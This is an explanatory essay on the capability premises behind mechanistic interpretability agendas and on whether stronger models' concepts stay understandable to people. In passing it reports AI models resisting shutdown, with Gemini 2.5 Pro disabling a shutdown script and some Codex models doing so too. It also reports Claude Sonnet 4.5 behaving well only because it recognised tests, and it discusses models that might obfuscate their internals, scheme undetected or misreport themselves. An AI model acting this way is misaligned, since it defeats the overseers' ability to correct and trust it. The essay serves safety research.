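# What mechanistic interpretability agendas assume about how capable AI models will be

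## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what does it take for granted?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Engineers design how a network learns, but not what it learns. Training produces a language model's abilities in the form of an enormous collection of numbers, with no record of what the numbers are for. Most testing compares a model's inputs with its outputs and does not examine the computations in between. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for success, in which understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

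Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability comes from AI safety. A model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and its outputs alone might never reveal this. Several groups have therefore drawn up agendas, which are stated plans for what interpretability should achieve for safety and how. Every agenda rests on premises, which are things that must be true of models for the plan to work, whether or not the plan mentions them. Some premises may hold for present models but fail for more capable ones. It therefore matters where a method's capability range ends, meaning the range of model ability over which the method is meant to work.

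### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Each run of the network from input to next token is called a forward pass, and it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one such list for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), this additive structure makes transformers unusually open to this sort of analysis.

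A list of *d* numbers, such as a model's activations, is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The field's basic unit is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's own computation that the model represents internally. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2024 and concerns Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature it describes corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Anthropic reports that this feature is active on English mentions of the bridge, on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. If φ is the feature's direction and *h* the model's activations, the projection φᵀ*h* measures roughly how strongly the feature is present.

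Researchers can also use that direction to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by adding the direction to its activations or subtracting it. When Anthropic turned up the strength of the bridge feature, Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature must predict the presence of a concept, and intervening on it must affect behaviour related to that concept.

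One reader objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for the inputs that activate it most strongly, but most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Even if the name fits the strongest activations, it may describe the rest poorly.

Probing starts instead with a named property. The researcher collects examples with and without it, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the model's activations. Probes take little compute and don't require a catalogue of everything else the model represents. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) points out that they show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. A sufficiently powerful probe may even succeed mostly because of what it learned in its own training, with very little coming from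 the model.

A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin.

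Researchers can't simply read features off individual neurons, because a single neuron may respond to both cats and cars. This can happen because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A space of many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions at nearly right angles to each other, so the overlap causes little interference.

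The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. The part of the activations it fails to reproduce is its reconstruction error. The bridge feature came from such a dictionary. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million entries, all for one layer in the middle of the model.

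### Working hypotheses about networks

None of this machinery would make sense if networks were not organised in a certain way, and two works of 2026 try to say what way that is. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute three working assumptions to the field: that networks encode the state of internal variables in their activations, as features; that successive layers combine these features in circuits; and that the circuits together implement algorithms of which people can understand some description. They go on to list four more specific assumptions, which they call core and often implicit:

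- linear representability: features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space;
- locality: features and circuits sit in particular parts of the model;
- sparsity: any one feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs;
- compositionality: complex representations and computations arise from simpler, modular ones.

The bridge feature fits the first three because it is a direction, lies in one layer, and is inactive on most texts. The Dallas circuit illustrates the fourth.

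The list in Barez and colleagues is different. They set out four core hypotheses, none of them rigorously proven, and only the first overlaps squarely with the other list. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which comes in two strengths. On the strong version directions are the best way to represent every concept, so that activations break down approximately into a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

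where each φ is the direction of a feature and each α its strength on the input at hand. On the weak version this is true of some concepts only. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version. The strong one has counterexamples, among them the circular features for days of the week and months of the year that Bereska and Gavves describe, which language models use for calendar arithmetic. They also recount a case that turned out the other way. Researchers had trained a model on moves in the board game Othello, and at first only a nonlinear probe could recover the position of the black and white pieces from its activations. Later work described the same board in terms of the player's own pieces and the opponent's, and a linear probe was enough. The representation had been linear all along, but the first researchers had looked for the wrong concept.

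According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are common, and sparse autoencoders recover millions of features, both of which are consistent with the hypothesis. But Barez and colleagues caution that neurons can acquire mixed meanings even when features don't outnumber dimensions, and that dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders can return interpretable features where there is no superposition.

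The third is privileged access, the idea that a language model can, with suitable prompting or training, report things about its internals that outsiders could not reliably infer from its behaviour. The evidence is mixed. Models sometimes detect when an experimenter injects a concept into their activations, but in another experiment they predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, no better than that of other models.

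The last hypothesis, universality, is that models that learn similar tasks independently develop similar internals. The weak version concerns the algorithms models learn, while the strong version concerns their representations. Similar circuits recur across models, which supports the weak version. On the strong version, Simon and colleagues report that models become more similar as their size and performance increase, but that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured.

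Nearly all of these are claims about how networks are organised, and researchers can test them on existing networks. For example, experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet can settle whether the bridge feature is a direction in that model. The hypotheses can also fail for reasons unrelated to capability, since a model doesn't need advanced skills to know that Tuesday follows Monday. A premise about capability covers a range of models, including some that nobody has trained yet, and success with the less capable ones does not establish that it holds for the more capable ones. The third working assumption on Simon and colleagues' list, about what people can understand, is already close to a premise of this kind. They want a mathematical theory to clarify the conditions under which the field's assumptions hold or fail, and a model's level of capability is one such condition.

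### Four premises about capability

Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse engineer a model almost completely. Pragmatic interpretability uses partial understanding to solve specific safety tasks, such as detecting whether a model is deceiving its user. Premises therefore have strong and weak forms, as linearity and universality do. Near-complete understanding requires the strong form of a premise, while the weak form is enough to detect one specific property.

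The *comprehensibility premise* is that people can understand the features on which a model's behaviour depends. The strong form covers every feature that makes a difference, as well as the ways in which features combine. The weak form requires only that people can define the property they are looking for and recognise instances of it well enough to label examples for a probe; they need not understand the model's other concepts. What the premise claims also depends on the definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues allow that a concept may have no natural human description, but they use "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as independent components of the model, whether or not these match human ideas, because features may diverge from human intuition as models surpass human abilities. The wider definition is safer,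 because the narrow one makes part of the premise true by definition and excludes the concepts that nobody can name.

The *tractability premise* is that people can untangle the features a model holds in superposition with the resources available to them. Near-complete understanding requires this for practically all features, with a reconstruction error too small to conceal anything that matters for safety. Using a single probe requires far less. For example, the direction for deception must be distinct enough from other features that share its dimensions that the probe doesn't flag something harmless, such as planning a surprise party.

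The *single-pass premise* is that one forward pass is the right unit of study, so explaining passes explains the behaviour in question. The Dallas circuit fits this premise well because the whole inference happens within one pass. In its strong form, the premise is that explanations of separate passes together explain whatever the model does over thousands of tokens. The weak form requires only that the property of interest leave a readable trace in the activations of at least one pass that somebody inspects. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token, and that behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to summarise.

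Finally, the *non-obfuscation premise* is the assumption that a model's internals do not mislead those who read them. Obfuscation is any change, deliberate or not, that makes the internals look different to a reading tool while the computation stays the same. The strong form of the premise rules out obfuscation in every part of the computation that matters. The weak form requires only that the target property keep the internal signature that the probe learned to detect, even if training has put pressure on the model to lose it. Barez and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn to resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components.

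The weak forms of the four premises are easier to satisfy, but they support fewer conclusions. Each must hold separately for every property that one wants to monitor, and a probe can't help with a failure that nobody has thought to name. Showing from the internals that a model contains no mechanism for deception anywhere requires something close to the strong form of all four premises. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though the circuit may lie in the other 70%.

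### Why an unstated premise matters

Every branch of physics breaks down outside some range of conditions. Simon and colleagues note that physicists teach these limits along with the theory, so that people can rely on it. When nobody has stated the assumptions behind an interpretability method, its users aren't told its limits, and they won't find them through ordinary testing.

Suppose a developer builds a probe for deception. It separates honest from deceptive examples that were not in its training data, and steering the model along the probe's direction makes the model more or less honest. These are good tests, but they use only today's models and don't vary capability. Now the developer trains the same kind of probe on a much stronger model. The probe still returns a score for every input, but the developer can't tell from a low score alone whether there is no deception, the model now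 represents deception in some other way, or the deception develops over many forward passes and isn't visible in the one being inspected.

Barez and colleagues call this silent failure. A steering vector that stops working raises no error, and a monitor built on SAE features can miss dangerous activations once those features no longer track the right concept. They are mainly concerned with inputs that differ from the test data, but the problem is arguably worse when models become more capable. People can label new kinds of input and test the method again, but if the comprehensibility premise fails, they may no longer be able to tell which labels are correct, which would make the test unreliable too.

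Reconstruction error is a partial exception, because a developer can measure it and watch it grow from one model to the next. But the explanation can be wrong even when the error is low, because an SAE can reproduce a model's activations accurately while computing them differently from the model. When a premise is stated, developers know what to check again when a stronger model arrives, and outsiders can ask whether anyone has checked, though stating it does not prevent any of these failures.

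## What capability level do the main agendas say they are meant for?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is both the oldest and the clearest statement of where interpretability might stop working. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The text grew out of long conversations with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Evan Hubinger warns that it is his interpretation of Olah's beliefs and may not match them. Olah accepted it as a fairly accurate description of his views at the time, though he credited much of the thinking to colleagues. Later agendas mostly specify dates, tasks or network sizes instead of a capability level.

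### A curve that falls after human level

Olah liked to explain his view with a graph of how interpretable models are as they get stronger. The curve starts high because the simplest models are easy to understand. A linear regression that predicts house prices, for example, has one coefficient for floor area and another for the building's age. The curve then drops, Olah theorized, because mid-sized networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only partly match them. Stronger networks have room for the right concepts, so the curve rises again until about human level. Beyond that, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making models harder to interpret again.

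There was some evidence that models become easier to interpret as they get more capable. Olah had found the concepts in InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than those in the older and weaker AlexNet. But both networks only label pictures, so the later peak and decline in interpretability were extrapolated, and Hubinger presents the decline as a hypothesis.

"Human level" is also hard to place on a single axis, since a system can be far better than people at one thing and useless at everything else. A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate without examining it, but he expected it to have abstractions that human players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He pictured the downward slope in general the same way, with abstractions that take more and more work to understand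 but are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them. On this view, the comprehensibility premise doesn't fail at any particular point, but a developer with a few weeks before a release may not have time to do the work that understanding requires.

Hubinger concludes that if the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, "though perhaps not for very far past AGI". He thinks that would still be very valuable if AI improves gradually. He also suspects that the curve falls because it relies on an unaided human reader, and that a reader with AI assistance might avoid the fall.

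Deception sets a separate limit. Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability, in which developers inspect a model before deployment and start again if it has learned something dangerous. Hubinger adds that auditing works as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools, which makes the non-obfuscation premise an explicit condition. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that training itself could break this condition, because rewarding a model for looking right in an interpretability interface might teach it to fool the interface's users. Hubinger doesn't tie the condition to a capability level. But deceiving the tools takes skill, and models might acquire that skill before their concepts become alien, in which case the usable range would end before the curve turns down.

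The plan was also very ambitious about how fully people could understand a network. Olah imagined something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network, and researchers could inspect every neuron if necessary to produce it. This was not absurd for image models, since some of their neurons responded to recognisable things such as wheels and cars. An image classifier also produces its label in a single forward pass, so the single-pass premise needed no defence.

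The standard objection to Olah's approach was that it would fail on models that could plan, used language or were very large. He considered this reasonable, but replied that in 2013 nobody had expected researchers to understand vision models as well as they did by 2019, so people should be wary of raising the standard after researchers had met it. Language did later cause problems, because most neurons in language models had mixed meanings and studying them one by one no longer made sense.

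### Network size and alien concepts

By 2023 superposition had become the main obstacle. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on long-term goals, Olah (2023) says his team's research focuses on resolving it and describes what might become possible afterwards. Anthropic's summary of the note mentions analyzing massive neural networks, which might naively seem intractable for a mechanistic approach. Here the premise that such analysis is tractable appears openly, as a problem that researchers still have to solve.

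Scale here means the size of a network, which is related to capability but distinct from it. A larger network may contain many more features that are no harder for a person to understand, and a network may also learn an alien concept without growing. Even if researchers completely solved superposition, they would still not know where Olah's curve turns down, because they might be unable to interpret some of the features they had cleanly separated.

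Olah had placed alien concepts in models above human level. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, pointed to much weaker systems that work in unfamiliar ways. A language model 1% the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is better than people at predicting the next token. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape, and some identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2) using a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Researchers worked out the method only in retrospect.

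Sharkey and colleagues cite this "potentially alien cognition" as the reason to reverse engineer networks instead of only probing for familiar concepts. They also hope to learn from models that outperform scientists, for example by finding out what a protein-folding model knows about proteins. This requires the comprehensibility premise to hold for superhuman systems, at least in narrow fields. They therefore see the capability range where Olah's curve falls as one of the most rewarding to study, and their list of goals sets no upper limit on capability.

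The examples from Sharkey and colleagues suggest that strangeness depends on the task as well as on general ability, which makes a single curve look too simple. The modular addition case is also encouraging, because people eventually understood a method they had not anticipated. But the Fourier transform was standard mathematics long before the network used it, so the researchers only needed to recognise it. Fingers and elephant hide are odd cues, but anyone can understand them once they are pointed out. The protein models are the only example that may contain knowledge no person has, and Sharkey and colleagues ask what people could learn from them but do not yet have an answer.

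### A target with a date

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company aims by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the longer term, he hopes for a kind of brain scan for AI, which he compares to medical MRI. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users talk the model out of its safeguards. He expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

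A date is a strange way to specify a capability range, because the range then depends on how fast AI improves. Amodei also writes that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both happen on schedule, the tools will have to work on systems at or above the level of the best human experts, which is around or past the peak of Olah's curve. Amodei describes time as the obstacle. He calls the situation a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and proposes chip export controls partly because a one- or two-year lead would give democracies some time to work on interpretability.

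Amodei's own forecast is slower than the company's goal. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The forecast and the goal are compatible, since a company can aim for something earlier than it expects to get it, and finding most problems is less than a full diagnosis. Amodei also stresses that success isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find a model's faults. Still, if he is right about the pace of AI, his forecast allows for several years in which very powerful systems exist before interpretability can reliably diagnose their problems.

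It is also unclear how anyone would establish that the target had been met. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so nobody can say what share of them the tools have found. Researchers can measure that share only for problems they planted themselves. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This was a good test of the tools on a model of that time, but it is weak evidence of how well they would find unplanted flaws in a much more capable model.

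His estimates imply that most of the work remained. He believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the roughly 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% at best. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expects there to be millions.

Amodei's plan requires more than Hubinger's 2019 account did on deception. Amodei wants to look inside a model because its behaviour may hide deception, so his plan depends on models that can mislead people with their outputs but do not mislead them with their activations. Hubinger had made that a condition of auditing, but for Amodei, catching deceptive models is one of the main purposes of the scan.

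*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* replies to the common argument that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems, and cites Amodei's essay as an example of that argument. The writer once held that view. The post originally attacked the stronger claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but the writer later acknowledged that Amodei doesn't explicitly make that claim.

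### Giving up on complete understanding

The biggest change of direction came in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse engineering was no longer its main aim. The team now works on specific problems it considers important for making AGI go well, and uses whatever method is simplest, whether or not the method explains anything about the model's internals.

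The team says its approach would lose much of its appeal without two beliefs: that the main priority is for AGI to go well, and that the work should produce useful results within about ten years. Either belief is enough to motivate some of the approach. The team especially values work that produces useful results within two to five years, because it thinks AGI could come that soon. It argues that even if AGI were twenty years away, research would progress faster with frequent checks against reality.

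Both beliefs are about the researchers' priorities and schedule, not what models will be like, and the list includes none of the four premises. The team does discuss future models in an appendix, where it answers the objection that AGI might be fundamentally different from today's systems. It thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to current language models. This is the closest the agenda comes to giving a capability range, which extends to the first dangerous systems if they resemble the ones researchers can study now.

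That belief arguably matters more than either of the two on the list, because the team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are problems on present models that stand in for problems on future ones. Its leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose rate of misbehaviour in existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a deep understanding of the model.

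Google DeepMind wants to be able to do the same with highly capable future models. Nobody can experiment on those models yet. The team regards Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available substitutes but expects future models to differ qualitatively in many ways. The technique will carry over only if a stronger model still represents "this is a test" in a way that a simple pair of prompts can isolate.

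In a footnote, the team suggests a way to imitate one difficulty of superhuman AI with today's models. People may be unable to judge a superhuman system's outputs, so researchers could avoid reading the current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. The idea is clever because it varies the capability gap between the model and its overseers, but it doesn't change the model's concepts, so it can't show whether a superhuman model's concepts would be harder to understand.

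The team gives several reasons for abandoning the earlier aim. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Superposition remains a serious problem, especially when a feature is spread over several layers. Models now generate long texts, hold long conversations and use external tools, which makes their algorithms more complex. Sparse autoencoders have a significant, persistent reconstruction error, and they did worse than the team had hoped on practical tasks. Networks also repair themselves. When an experimenter disables one component, others may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure what the component does. Finally, engineers can design models to be interpretable from the start, but the team sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

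Most of these are problems of tractability, and none is that the models' concepts have become alien. The team's impression is that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the structure but very little on the heuristics. Olah's curve could still be right, since individual concepts could get clearer as models improve while the total amount to understand grows much faster. But the rising part of the curve is less reassuring than it looks, because a model made of clear concepts can still contain too much for anyone to understand as a whole.

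The team regards complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, and doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. It would welcome even a very complicated method that verifiably worked on a proxy task.

### Evidence about one incident

In its companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the Google DeepMind team says it wants to gather evidence about individual incidents rather than prove that a model is safe. For example, if a model inserts a security vulnerability into important monitoring code, the team wants enough evidence to tell whether the model was scheming against its developers or just confused, since the two cases call for very different responses. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It chose this aim because it thinks interpretability is good at qualitative insights but weak at being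 complete or precise, and a proof of safety would need to be both complete and precise.

The team tried this on an easier case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models, sometimes disabled the shutdown script when it learned, while working through maths problems, that it would be shut down before finishing. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, still occasionally resisted shutdown even with the same fix.

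Explaining an incident relies much less on the four premises than proving that a model is safe. Investigators need to understand only what was relevant to one action, and they can check their explanation by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes. But somebody has to notice the incident first. The team concedes that if a model schemes while evading detection, there may be no conclusive evidence of it. More capable models will presumably be better at avoiding notice, so investigators could run out of incidents to study when those incidents matter most.

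Probes could fill some of this gap by monitoring a model for deception or sabotage while it runs, and the team recommends them as monitors that need little compute. The team also says that most existing methods implicitly assume a model does its reasoning in a single forward pass, which does not hold for models that reason at length.

### Agendas outside this line

Barez and colleagues sort the field into six research orientations, which can be used to check whether a major agenda is missing. The pragmatic orientation is DeepMind's. The ambitious one includes another agenda, which Gao published in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao argues that partial understanding can't guarantee safety in next-generation systems, and that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deceptive internal dynamics. Gao proposes to start with fairly loose measures of success and tighten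 them as methods improve. One measure is whether people's descriptions of features accurately predict when those features will be active. Another is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Gao and DeepMind both think that current tools fall far short, but they disagree about what future systems will require. DeepMind's approach is the better use of limited time if partial understanding is enough for the first dangerous models. But if those models can hide things in parts of the network that researchers don't understand, Gao's objection is decisive, though full understanding would be no easier to achieve.

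Two other agendas focus on training. Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms, while interpretability across time aims to predict undesirable behaviour early enough to prevent it. Some of their measurements don't require anyone to understand individual concepts, such as the local learning coefficient, which tracks a model's effective complexity as it learns. These methods depend less on a model's concepts being comprehensible to humans, but they rely on patterns found in today's training runs recurring in those of stronger models.

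Automated interpretability assumes that human labour is the bottleneck and gives much of the analysis to AI systems. Introspective interpretability asks a model to explain itself. The model needs some skill to report on its own internals, but Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable one might misreport them strategically. They conclude that self-reports can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. A programme at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, doesn't fit neatly into any of the six, because it seeks explanations that are useful even if no person understands them.

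The table compares the ambitious and pragmatic agendas. An agenda "states" a premise if it says outright that the premise holds or needs to hold, and "implies" it if its plan wouldn't work unless the premise held.

| Agenda | Date | Declared capability range | Premises stated, implied or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* | 2019 | Up to AGI, but perhaps not far past it | States comprehensibility up to about human level, tractability given enough effort, and non-obfuscation as a condition |
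| *Interpretability Dreams*, by Olah | May 2023 | Massive networks (a size, not a level of ability) | States tractability as a problem still to solve |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | No upper limit in the list of goals, which extends to systems that outperform scientists | States that AI concepts may be alien; implies that people can learn them |
| Amodei | April 2025 | "Even very advanced AI", with a target for 2027 | States tractability as a bet; implies comprehensibility and non-obfuscation |
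| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | The first dangerous systems, if they resemble current language models | Drops the strong forms of tractability and single-pass; implies weak forms of comprehensibility and non-obfuscation |
| Gao, as summarised by Barez and colleagues | 2025 | Next-generation systems | Implies strong forms of comprehensibility and tractability |

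## Do the concepts inside stronger models stay understandable to people?

Olah was guessing when he predicted that concepts would become alien above human level, and he left open whether people could ever learn all of them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define C_M as the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H as the set people understand, so C_M \ C_H contains the machine concepts that people don't currently understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "alien concepts" for those that no explanation could teach. On this definition, the comprehensibility premise can hold even if many concepts are unfamiliar, as long as the alien ones are few or irrelevant to safety.

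### Why models might converge on human concepts

The best-known optimistic argument is alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that basic features of the world lead almost any system that learns about it to the same concepts. For people and networks alike, for example, a tree is a more useful unit for prediction than half a tree plus the air beside it. Language might have a similar effect. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that learning a human language means learning its concepts.

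Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific guess in an interview he summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. He expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they started to use human concepts. Sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find better, alien concepts eventually, but systems "10x more intelligent than us" would probably still use concepts people can understand. People could then have those systems oversee anything much stronger. Shah had not seen Olah's views when he said this, so the two arrived at similar views independently. But both were relying on intuition, and Shah didn't say how to measure "10x more intelligent", so it is hard to tell whether his guess covers any current model.

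The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is easier to test. It claims that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned only from pictures and another only from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image they found the ten others closest to it in a vision model's activations, and for its caption the ten others closest to it in a language model's. If N_A and N_B are the two sets of neighbours and *k* is the size of each set, the score for that pair is

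|N_A ∩ N_B| / *k*

and the overall score is the average over all pairs. Stronger language models scored higher.

Several groups have since disputed what this means. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider models get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers that might match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one global measure of similarity, which compares the whole arrangement of inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and the neighbour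 score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because there are hardly any other cars. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million images, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. From a larger set, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the size of the set can't explain the whole drop. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that on reasoning benchmarks, recent models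 no longer followed the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies apply tests of different strength. Looking for ten neighbours among millions of images is a much finer test than looking for ten among a thousand, which explains at least part of the collapse. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a global trend when applied to the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. In their view, global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offered evidence of global agreement based on the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. But according to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links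 that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeated the neighbour test.

All sides can accept that vision and language models share broad categories. This gives some support to the comprehensibility premise, but these scores compare networks with other networks, which could converge on a concept that no person has. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement is expected from overlapping internet data, much of which people wrote or photographed. A system that learned without such data might not form the same categories. Safety monitoring also depends on fine distinctions, such as the one between bluffing in a negotiation and lying to the developer. At this finer level, language models agree closely with one another, at least in how they order items within a category, but much less with vision models. Fine-grained concepts therefore seem to depend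 on the kind of experience a system learns from, and no model learns from the same experience as a person.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. Even if two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways, that may not establish what either one represents.

### Why they might find better ones

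*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect an AGI's concepts to diverge from human ones. First, there may be many ways to divide up the world, and the human way may reflect human needs and brains. Second, some unfamiliar concepts may be more useful than ours for a given task. Third, the world may be very different from how people describe it, so a system that models it more accurately will move away from human concepts. The essay compares the difficulty of explaining such concepts to that of a modern physicist explaining how a bag of electronics works to people in the year 500.

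These reasons apply more strongly to some concepts than to others. The essay argues that a model that has learned to recognise dogs as people do is unlikely to drop that concept later for an alien one, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog. Theoretical concepts have been much less stable. Since the ancient Greeks, people have repeatedly replaced their fundamental physics, but not their idea of a dog. A system that did better physics than people would presumably replace current fundamental physics again. The essay also predicts that advanced systems will invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

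If this is right, Olah's single curve should be several, one for each kind of concept. The concept that a deception probe looks for would be fairly likely to stay understandable, since lying is a familiar human activity. A model's plan in advanced biochemistry would be harder to check, because the concepts that make the plan dangerous might be ones the model came up with itself.

A person can also think they understand a concept when they don't. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recalls an example from 2021. Researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, and found a compelling pattern. When they switched to another collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences. Their label had fitted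 only the examples they checked. BERT is a weak model and single neurons often have mixed meanings, so the case is limited evidence about alien concepts. But an alien concept could escape notice in the same way, because the nearest human word might fit every example a researcher looks at and fail on the inputs that matter. That is arguably worse than a feature nobody can name, because a developer at least knows that the unnamed feature is a problem.

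### Can people read the features of better vision models?

In early tests of whether people can understand the features of vision models, researchers found no sign that scale helps. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision and vision-language models, using 80 units from each. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable. Researchers later automated the test and traced most of the differences between models to a minority of very uninterpretable units, which they linked to superposition.

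The 2023 test had a flaw, however. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran it on two of the models but replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, above the 50% expected from guessing, because they could work out what the unit was *not* about and eliminate the wrong answer. Once Colin and colleagues allowed for this, the two models swapped places in the ranking.

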